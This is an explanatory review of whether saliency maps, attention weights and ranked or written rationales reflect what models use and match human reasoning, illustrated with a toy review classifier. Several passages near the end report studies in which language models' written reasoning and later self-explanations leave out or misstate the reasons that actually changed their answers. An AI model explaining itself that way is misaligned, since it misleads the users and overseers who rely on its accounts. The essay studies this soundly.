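# Do Saliency Maps and Ranked Rationales Reflect Human Reasoning, and Can Users Check?

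## What saliency maps and ranked rationales are, and what they are taken to show

Machine-learning models usually give an answer without anything a person would recognise as a reason. For example, a model might label a photograph "husky" or score how favourable a customer review is. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such outputs intelligible, have built many methods that mark the parts of the input that counted most. For images, the result is usually a saliency map, or heatmap, which shades each pixel or region by a score for its importance to the output. Text can be shaded the same way, word by word. It can also come with a ranked rationale, which lists words, features or reasons in order of their stated importance.

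These tools remain in wide use. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. 70.6% reported using feature attribution, the family of methods that gives each part of an input a score.

### A four-word review

For example, a very small model might rate the sentiment of short reviews by adding up one fixed weight per word, with no bias term (a constant added to every score). A total above zero counts as positive. In the review "great service thanks Monday", the weights are +2.0 for "great", +1.5 for "Monday", +0.5 for "thanks" and 0 for "service", so the score is 4.0. The ranked rationale is "great", "Monday", "thanks". A person asked to mark the words that make the review positive would mark "great" and "thanks".

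"Monday" has its weight because happy customers in the training data happened to mention Mondays. The example is invented, but real classifiers can learn similar accidental associations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. One of the words behind its predictions was "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

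### Scores from gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a model of the same additive kind. If the score for class $c$ is $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, where $I$ is the image written out as a long list of pixel values, then the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear. Close to one particular image $I_0$, though, a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

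$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The saliency map is the magnitude of $w$ at each pixel (for a colour image, the largest magnitude across the colour channels). One backward pass through the network, which training also uses, produces the whole map. Each pixel's value measures only how much the class score would change if that pixel changed slightly. In the review, the derivative for each word is its weight, so the method returns "great", "Monday", "thanks".

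Raw gradient maps of photographs tend to look like coloured noise, and researchers went on to develop many variants. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes how they multiplied the gradient by the input, averaged it over noisy copies of the image, or added it up along a path from a black image to the real one. At that stage, researchers compared the maps mainly by how they looked.

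Grad-CAM, one of the best-known variants, comes from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. It applies to convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of pattern detectors. Each detector $k$ in the last such layer produces a coarse grid of activations $A^k$ that records where in the image its pattern turned up. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ cells of that grid, which gives the detector a single weight, and then adds up the grids using those weights:

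$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, so only evidence in favour of the class remains. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid measured 14 by 14 cells. Enlarging it to the size of the photograph produces the soft coloured blobs that many people now associate with the word "heatmap".

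### Scores from removing and varying the input

Another family of methods changes the input and records how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of an image to find which ones mattered to the classification. The equivalent for text is deleting words. Deleting "Monday" lowers the review's score from 4.0 to 2.5, so "Monday" gets an importance score of 1.5.

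LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, makes many changes at once. It drops random subsets of the words, runs the original model on each damaged copy, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a simple model to the results. Formally, the explanation is

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the original model, $g$ is a candidate from a class $G$ of simple models, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how poorly $g$ approximates $f$ in the neighbourhood that $\pi_x$ defines around the input $x$. The term $\Omega$ penalises complexity, and in the text version it limits the explanation to $K$ words. With $K$ set to 2, the rationale for the review would shrink to "great" and "Monday". The fitted model's weights are the scores. For images, patches of similar pixels replace words.

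Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payout among players according to their average contribution. Their SHAP method treats features as players and the model's output as the payout:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

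$F$ is the full set of features, and $f(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction weights the subsets so that $\phi_i$ is the average change in output when feature $i$ is added, over every order in which the features could be added.

The choice of method can change even the sign of a feature's score, as one of their examples shows. A sickness score is 5 when a patient has either a fever or a cough, 2 when the patient has both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, adding the fever first raises the score by 5, and then adding the cough lowers it by 3. If the cough is added first, these effects swap, so each symptom averages +1 over the two orders. Another method removes one symptom at a time. Removing either raises the score from 2 to 5, so each symptom gets −3. The signs differ for the same model and patient because the first method measures what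 a symptom adds on average, while the second measures what would happen without it.

All these methods can agree on the review, because the features in a sum of weights don't interact, but SHAP still needs a baseline. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee derive $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, the weight times the gap between the feature's value and its average. With the word's absence as the baseline, this is just the weight, which gives the order great, Monday, thanks. The order can change if the baseline is an average review. Suppose "great" occurs in 40% of reviews and "Monday" in 10%. Then "great" gets 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2 and "Monday" gets 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, so "Monday" ranks first.

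### Attention weights

Some networks already contain numbers that look like importance scores, called attention weights. Each weight sets how much one part of the input contributes to the next computation, which is not the same as human attention, despite the name. Chaszczewicz gives the example of a model that answers "Where is Sandra?" from the text "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden". The largest weight fell on the second "garden", the word that a person would point to. Many papers have highlighted high-weight words to display a network's "reasoning process", but other researchers dispute this reading. It also has a technical problem, because attention operates at many layers and the input to a given layer is not necessarily the original words.

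### Rationales, extracted and written

A rationale is the part of an input offered as the reason for an output. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built the selection into the model. One network, the generator, picks words; a second, the encoder, has to predict from those words alone. Training minimises

$$\|\mathrm{enc}(z,x) - y\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda_1\|z\| \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

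where $z_t$ is 1 if the generator selects word $t$ and 0 if not. The opening term punishes wrong predictions, the middle one long selections, and the last one selections scattered across the text. No human marks enter the training. From a beer review that gave five stars for looks, the selected phrase was "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

More than one selection of words can be short and sufficient. In the four-word review, "great" alone, "Monday" alone, and "great" with "thanks" each yield a positive verdict. A person would mark exactly "great" and "thanks", and that pair leaves out more than a third of the score.

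Free-text rationales do not have to use the input's own words. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) shows a highlight and a free-text rationale for one pair of sentences, in which a white race dog runs on a track and a white race dog runs around his yard. The highlight marks words in the two sentences, while the free-text rationale, written by a person, explains the contradiction: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." Language models now write such sentences fluently. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), some systems predict first and then generate an explanation given the answer, some generate the explanation first and predict from it, and some learn to produce both together. A model that explains after predicting could write of the four-word review that "the customer praises the service and thanks the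 staff", which reads well but leaves out "Monday".

### From scores to a ranked list

To turn raw scores into a ranked list, a designer must decide whether to show evidence against the output (LIME can colour it differently, Grad-CAM discards it), whether to sort by size or by signed value, and where to set the cutoff. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) cut gradient maps at one standard deviation above the mean and kept the top five image patches from LIME. A ranked list also hides how far apart the scores are. "Monday" ranks just below "great" and just above "thanks", though it has three times the weight of "thanks". A list of single words also cannot show that two words mattered only in combination, so some newer methods, as Sun describes, score pairs of words or phrases.

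A saliency map also doesn't indicate which question it is meant to answer. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) finds no consensus on what saliency maps are for. Explaining why a model labeled a photo "husky" may require a different map from explaining why it chose "husky" over "Shih Tzu" for the same photo.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and four questions

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. In a companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they add that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful and whether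 or not the model was correct.

For the review, the rationale "Great, Monday, thanks" is faithful because the weights of those words made up the score, but most readers will find "Monday" odd. "Great, thanks" is plausible but misdescribes the model because it leaves out "Monday". Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and believes that the explanation describes how the model reached the prediction.

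Anyone who looks at a highlight therefore faces four questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

- Does it show what the model used? This is faithfulness, and in the review anyone can check it against the weights. In a deep network nobody can read the answer off in this way.
- Does it match what people themselves would mark? Two of the three listed words do. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that researchers use this kind of overlap to measure plausibility.
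- What does a reader infer from it? One reader might take "Monday" as a sign of a broken model, another as news about the Monday staff. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, observe that researchers have put much more work into producing explanations than into how people understand them.
- Does it lead to better decisions? Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would do better at their task, since nonsense highlights would warn them off, and yet every highlight would be false as an account of the model.

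### The assumption

When a saliency map highlights sensible places, people often conclude in one step that the model must have reasoned much as a person would. This follows only if the map is faithful, a person would choose the same places, and choosing the same places means reasoning in the same way.

*Shared Interest* is the clearest example of treating saliency as a model's reasoning. Boggust and colleagues compare "model reasoning (via saliency)" with "human reasoning (via ground truth annotations)". When a model classifies an image correctly and its salient pixels closely match the human annotation, they describe the model as "correct in ways that tightly align with human reasoning". They acknowledge research on whether saliency methods are reliable, but treat it as a separate issue.

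Other papers make a milder form of this assumption, or imply it only in their wording. Simonyan and colleagues expected the most influential pixels to lie on the object. Selvaraju and colleagues describe a Grad-CAM map as "where the model has to look" to reach a decision. Ribeiro and colleagues discuss a network that mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. LIME highlighted the fretboard, and they argue that this should increase trust in the classifier despite its wrong answer, because it was "not acting in an unreasonable manner". Lundberg and Lee tested SHAP on the premise that good explanations agree with those of people who understand the model. This premise is easier to defend because their participants knew the rule that produced the score, whereas people who mark up a photograph or a review don't know how the network produces its output.

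Recent work goes further and trains models for this match. *Saliency-R1* (2026) rewards a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, for saliency-map alignment, and presents the resulting maps as reflecting the model's reasoning process. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) trains attention weights towards the words that people marked. As the training pushed harder for a match, a score for word-level agreement with those marks rose from 0.122 to 0.678 while classification accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that agreement depends partly on how strongly the developer trains for it.

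Some papers do not make this inference. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) measures human alignment and faithfulness separately, and *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) treats them as distinct goals, both worth having. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) holds that a model that produces a plausible free-text rationale should be credited with generating a rationale, but not with explaining its decision. Wiegreffe and Marasović report a proposal to replace the term "rationale" with "highlights" because "rationale" implies human-like intent.

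The assumption is still attractive, partly because it is convenient. *Explanation Alignment* points out that the comparison is simple, because saliency maps lie over the input image and so do the boxes and outlines that people have already drawn for other purposes. Practitioners rely on something similar. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% checked explanations against expert knowledge, while 23.5% either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it. Overlap with human marks also looks like a way to measure whether a model is accurate "for the right reasons", as *Shared Interest: Human Annotations vs. AI Saliency* (2020), an early demonstration, says it should be in high-stakes uses.

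The assumption that a sensible highlight means a sound, human-like model probably appeals most because common sense does sometimes catch a bad model. A reader needs no training in machine learning to see that "Posting" is a poor reason to file a message under atheism, or that "Monday" is a poor reason to call a review positive. But these cases show only that a senseless highlight can reveal a faulty model, which doesn't imply that a model with sensible highlights is sound or reasons like a human. A rationale that listed only "great" and "thanks" would look sensible even if the model still counted "Monday" toward a positive rating.

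## Whether the highlights show what the model used

A simple experiment can show whether a rationale leaves out words the model used. A researcher deletes the rationale's words from the input, runs the model on the remaining text, and measures how much the model's confidence in its original prediction drops. If the model also relied on other words, much of that confidence will remain.

Classifiers usually report confidence as a probability, computed by passing the raw score $s$ through the logistic function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The review's score of 4.0 becomes a probability of 0.982 that the review is positive. Without "great" and "Monday", the model's top two words, the score is 0.5 and the probability is 0.622. Without "great" and "thanks", the two words a person would mark, the score is 1.5 and the probability is 0.818.

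### Deletion tests

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, made this kind of deletion into a pair of standard scores. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that a model gives to its predicted class $j$ on the text $x$, and let $r$ be the rationale. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

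Comprehensiveness is how much the probability drops after removing the rationale, so a high score is good. Sufficiency is how much it drops after keeping only the rationale, so a low score is good. The scores for the four-word review are as follows.

| Rationale | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability on it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great, Monday | 0.622 | 0.360 | 0.971 | 0.011 |
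| great, thanks | 0.818 | 0.164 | 0.924 | 0.058 |
| service | 0.982 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.482 |

Comprehensiveness clearly separates the top two rows. Sufficiency hardly does, because "great" and "thanks" are enough on their own for a confident verdict. Someone who ran only the sufficiency test could easily miss "Monday". A rationale that lists all three weighted words gets the best possible scores, so comparisons make sense only between rationales of similar length.

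Deletion tests can give misleading scores. Suppose another model labels a review positive if it contains "great" or "thanks". When a review contains both, deleting either word changes nothing, so each scores zero for comprehensiveness, although the label depends entirely on the pair. Deletion can also leave unnatural text such as "service thanks", and a model that has never seen such text in training may become less confident because the text is odd, regardless of what evidence was removed. Covering parts of a photograph causes the same problem, so Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, pasted in patches from a blurred copy of the image to keep it closer to a real one. DeYoung and colleagues themselves say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question.

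The model of Lei and colleagues avoids the problem only in its encoder, which never sees the words outside the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues count such rationales as faithful by construction, but the generator reads the whole review before it selects anything. It could in principle learn to select "great" only when "Monday" is also there. The encoder would then respond to "great", and the rationale would not show that "Monday" had affected the prediction.

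### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights might seem to need no test, since the network computes its answer with them. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, questioned this for a design that was then common in text processing. A recurrent encoder reads the text in both directions and produces a hidden state $h_t$, a list of numbers, for each word $t$. The attention component gives each hidden state a weight $\hat\alpha_t$, and the network predicts from the weighted sum:

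$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \hat\alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat y = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Across their datasets, the average correlation between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. With leave-one-out scores, which record how the output changes when one word is removed, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention, so noise in the measure probably doesn't explain attention's low correlations. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent encoder with a simple one that handles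 each word separately, the average correlation with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspected that the recurrent encoder caused the low correlations, because it mixes information from other words into each word's hidden state before attention is applied. A large weight on that state therefore can't be read as a large weight on the word itself.

In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention weights would change a model's prediction, keeping the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For one negative film review, the original weights stressed "waste" and the alternative ones stressed "was", yet both gave a probability of 0.01 that the review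 was positive, and a heatmap of either set would have looked like an explanation. The main exception was a task of detecting diabetes in hospital records, where a few words signal the diagnosis and changing the weights did change the output for patients predicted to be diabetic.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but challenged the search for alternative weights. A trained network computes its weights with a component trained together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace set them by hand, separately for each text. The average film review in the data has 179 words, so it would be surprising if no alternative turned up with that many weights to adjust and only one output to preserve. The existence of another explanation also doesn't make the original one false.

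Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests. They first gave every word the same weight. This barely hurt performance on two news datasets, so attention contributed almost nothing there and its weights could not explain much. They also retrained the network from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary on their own. The weights stayed fairly stable on one dataset of film-review sentences but varied a good deal for the non-diabetic patients.

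In another test, they took the weights from the trained recurrent network and put them into a much simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, the simpler network reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with the recurrent network's weights. The trained weights therefore contain information about which words matter to the task.

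Finally, they trained a complete rival network to copy the original's predictions while moving its attention elsewhere, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where the first term is the distance between the two networks' predictions and the second rewards distance between their weights. Such rivals exist, though their weights strayed less far than the ones that Jain and Wallace had found by hand. They also made poor guides. On film reviews the simple network scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with a rival's, although on one of the four datasets, which concerned anaemia, the rival's did just as well.

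Each side established less than its title suggests. Jain and Wallace showed that attention over a recurrent encoder agrees poorly with other measures of importance, and nobody in the exchange disputed it. They did not show that a trained network could just as easily have attended to "was". Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that trained weights are far from arbitrary, but their borrowed-weights test measures only whether the weights pick out words that help predict the label. A person's marks might pass the same test while revealing nothing about the network. Wiegreffe and Pinter also concede that the rival weights they found are a reason for caution for anyone who wants attention to provide one true explanation.

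Later work narrows the disagreement. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) measured how much information each hidden state carries about the output. With a recurrent encoder and one common form of attention, the larger weights tended to fall on the more informative states, except where the weights were nearly equal. This is consistent with both earlier papers, because a weight can reflect how informative a hidden state is without reliably showing which words mattered. The networks in this dispute had a single attention layer on top of the encoder, whereas today's language models stack many, which further mixes information from different words.

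### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether some saliency maps for images depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working back from the output towards the image, and compared the maps before and after. They also shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels. A method that explains what a network has learned should give different maps in both cases.

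Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test, but Guided Backprop and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, which makes its maps much crisper. Maps of a bird from both failed methods still showed the bird after the network had lost everything it had learned. Adebayo and colleagues found these maps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that involves no model or training. An outline of the object looks like a good explanation to people because they would look at the object themselves.

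With methods that multiply the gradient by the input, the bird stayed visible because the input was part of the product, so someone looking at the picture would notice little change. But the signs of the scores, which separate evidence for the class from evidence against it, became unrelated to the original signs almost at once.

Critics have since shown that passing or failing these checks means less than it seemed to. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so maps of a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it because of the picture itself. They designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the image. In one, each input paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Maps of the trained network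 highlighted the espresso, while maps of a random network highlighted both halves. Guided Backprop passed this test, as did the plain gradient.

Binder and colleagues found a flaw in the scoring. Researchers often compare the maps by structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look, which includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of corresponding patches in the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of zero, so the factor is tiny and the method that drew them appears highly sensitive to the model. The same effect makes noisy gradient maps appear more sensitive. Randomising the top layers also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake cannot influence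 the output, whatever the upper layers do, and a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues instead covered image regions in order of importance, Guided Backprop did substantially better than the plain gradient, which reversed the ranking from randomisation.

The test still has a modest use. If a method produces nearly the same map for a trained and an untrained network on the images that someone cares about, the map cannot help that person find out what training did. If the maps differ, the method has met only a low standard, because maps of random noise would also differ.

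### Cues that nobody suspects

People often want to know whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, as with "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built models with known faults to test whether explanations would reveal them. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to an image from another class switched the prediction to the class trained with it more than 85% of the time. For normal models, the rate had to be below 10%.

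When the researchers knew the cue and tested images that contained it, saliency maps could confirm that the model relied on the tag or the stripes. They did worse with the blur, which has no clear shape to highlight. If an investigator does not know the cue and happens to inspect images without it, the methods could not conclusively tell a faulty model from a normal one. The four-word review shows why. "Monday" is easy to spot in the rationale for a review that mentions it, but the same model's rationale for "great service thanks" would be "great, thanks", which looks normal.

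The maps also gave false alarms, suggesting that a normal model depended on a cue it ignored. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to remove the tag and run the model again. In an accompanying study with 200 people, none of the explanations helped people detect the faulty models if they had not heard about possible cues. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It proposes a common scale for different kinds of explanation and argues that some of them may be effective for unknown cues. All these experiments assume honest explanations, but developers can manipulate highlights to point away from what the model uses.

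### Impossibility theorems

Some of these failures might disappear with better methods, but others follow from how the scores are defined. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022) concerns methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output at the baseline, which may be an average over many inputs. It is linear if the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. When a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, these methods compute each feature's score from that feature's function alone.

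Under those properties, a score depends only on the function's value at the input and its value at the baseline, so the function's shape near the input can vary. To illustrate the proof idea with an invented example, suppose a lender's model uses only the number of years at an address, the applicant has 5, and the baseline is an equal mix of people with 0 and 10 years. Models A and B join the following points with straight lines.

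| Years at address | 0 | 4 | 5 (applicant) | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Output of model B | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Models A and B both output 5 for the applicant and average 2 over the baseline, so the SHAP score is 3 in both. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of 0 years, gives a score of 5 in both. But one more year raises A's output to 6 and lowers B's to 4, so a user who sees only the scores can't tell whether the applicant should stay another year.

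The theorem extends this result to any rule that predicts from the scores how a model behaves near an input. For any such rule, there are pairs of models that get identical scores and behave in opposite ways, so the rule can do no better than random guessing. The class of possible models must be rich enough to bend near the input and compensate elsewhere, a condition that neural networks easily meet. The baseline also must not sit entirely in the small region being asked about, because that would leave no room to compensate. The theorem doesn't cover the four-word model, because a plain sum of weights cannot bend. It doesn't cover the plain gradient either, because the gradient isn't complete, and the gradient would distinguish A from B immediately, though only for small changes. The theorem shows that the methods it covers can fail, but not how often they do on a given network. Bilodeau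 and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and querying the model repeatedly, which for the applicant means entering 6 instead of 5.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls it unsurprising that simple scores fail on highly complex models, and reports that they fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. But the models in the earlier theorem are also simple, since model A needs only two straight pieces and model B only three. *Sum-of-Parts* also proposes scoring groups of features together.

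Correlated features cause a different difficulty for ranked lists. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a four-line, computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. They use "complete" in another sense, to mean that the ranking puts every feature above or below every other. When two features carry much the same information, equally good models exist that rank them in opposite orders. A faithful ranking has to match each model's order, so it cannot also stay the same across models, as stability requires. Ranking the two features as tied would avoid the conflict, but a complete ranking cannot contain ties.

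Caraker and colleagues give the example of a credit model with income and debt-to-income ratio as inputs. When the model is retrained 20 times on the same data with different random seeds, income can be the top factor in about half the runs and the ratio in the other half. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the scores over 25 or more models reduces reversals to below 1% but leaves interchangeable features tied. The list from a single model may still describe that model correctly, but the next version, trained on the same data, might put a different reason first.

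### Whether written reasons name what moved the answer

A free-text rationale has no scores to compare, but experimenters can still test it by changing the input. Deleting "Monday" lowers the review's probability from 0.982 to 0.924, so an explanation that mentions only the service and the staff omits a word that affected the prediction. Most language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence against treating this text as a record of how the model reached its answer. In some studies, the reasoning omitted factors that had changed the answer. In others, models did not use details they had just written, or learned to produce irrelevant reasoning and still answered correctly.

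Levy and colleagues explain this with a thought experiment. You have to solve a problem on a whiteboard, but every ten seconds your memory resets, and in each interval you can only read the board and add one word. You would write down whatever your next self needs, perhaps in shorthand, and leave out most of the working. A language model is in a similar position. If $S_k$ is the text so far and $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, then each step is

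$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

where $\oplus$ means adding to the end. The text is all that carries over from one step to the next. It can therefore be essential to the answer without describing the computation, much as the numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 are essential to computing the next Catalan number, 42, but don't show the formula. A program could even store every number with 10 added and subtract it at the end, and a reader who took the numbers at face value would be wrong about all of them.

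Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested how written reasoning influences a model's answer and what the model writes about it afterwards. They asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, in which one item appeared more than 99% of the time without intervention. Then they inserted a reason to leave that item out into the model's reasoning and let the model continue. Some reasons were hateful (avoid Einstein because he is human) and others mild (propagandists have misused his name). Afterwards they asked the model why the item was missing.

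| Model | Item still listed, hateful reason | Reason acknowledged | Item still listed, mild reason | Reason acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The inserted reasons clearly affected the answers, and in line with their ordinary English meaning. For example, inserting a sentence against Einstein removed him from the answer. This is some evidence against the idea that models read their own reasoning in a private code, at least for instructions this direct. The later explanations were much less reliable. Most gave reasons other than the inserted one, such as wanting a diversity of fields.

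The reported acknowledgement rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up answers, one for each list with an inserted reason, so the total seems to include lists that still contained the item. If so, DeepSeek-R1 may have acknowledged the mild reason in as many as 63% of the cases where it took effect, though the figure for the hateful reason would still be below 7%. Training against hateful language could account for part of that difference. The models date from 2025, and Hao and colleagues had to leave out closed models because their full reasoning is not public.

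In this experiment, anyone who read the original reasoning would have found the sentence that removed Einstein, but the explanation the model wrote on request usually left it out. Many users can see only that explanation.

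## How closely highlights match what people look at or mark

A highlight can be entirely faithful and still fall where no person would look for a reason, as "Monday" does in the four-word review. To measure how often this happens, researchers compare a model's highlights with marks people made on the same input. The resulting score, called human overlap, can go from good to poor with a change in the formula, in what people were doing when they made their marks, or in the method that produced the highlights.

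### Measures of overlap

The simplest measures treat the highlights and the human marks as sets. Boggust and colleagues use three of them in *Shared Interest*. With $S$ for the features that the saliency method selects and $G$ for the features that people marked (the "ground truth"), they are

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|}, \qquad \text{ground truth coverage} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{saliency coverage} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}$$

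Intersection over union (IoU) reaches 1 only if the highlights and the human marks are identical. Ground truth coverage is the share of the human marks that are also highlighted, and saliency coverage is the share of the highlights that are also marked by people. The model's top two words for the review are "great" and "Monday", while a person would mark "great" and "thanks". Only one of the three distinct words is in both sets, so IoU is 1/3 and each coverage score is 1/2.

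These scores depend on the cutoff. A three-word rationale would also include "thanks", which would raise IoU to 2/3 and ground truth coverage to 1 with no change in the model. *Explanation Alignment* also uses the Pointing Game, which needs no cutoff because it checks only whether the highest-scoring feature lies inside the human marks. The review passes because its highest-scoring word, "great", is marked, and "Monday" doesn't affect the result.

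Rank correlation also avoids a cutoff, but it needs human marks that come in degrees. Suppose ten people mark the review, and all ten choose "great", seven "thanks", two "service" and none "Monday". Spearman's formula for $n$ items, where $d_i$ is the difference between an item's two ranks, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The model ranks the words in the order great, Monday, thanks, service, and the people rank them in the order great, thanks, service, Monday. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 6, so $\rho = 1 - 36/60 = 0.4$. As with Kendall's $\tau$, a score of 1 would mean identical rankings.

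Eye trackers record fixations, the points where the eyes pause, and researchers have special scores for them. Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) rescales the model's map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then averages its values over the set $F$ of $N$ fixated locations:

$$\text{NSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in F}\frac{s_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

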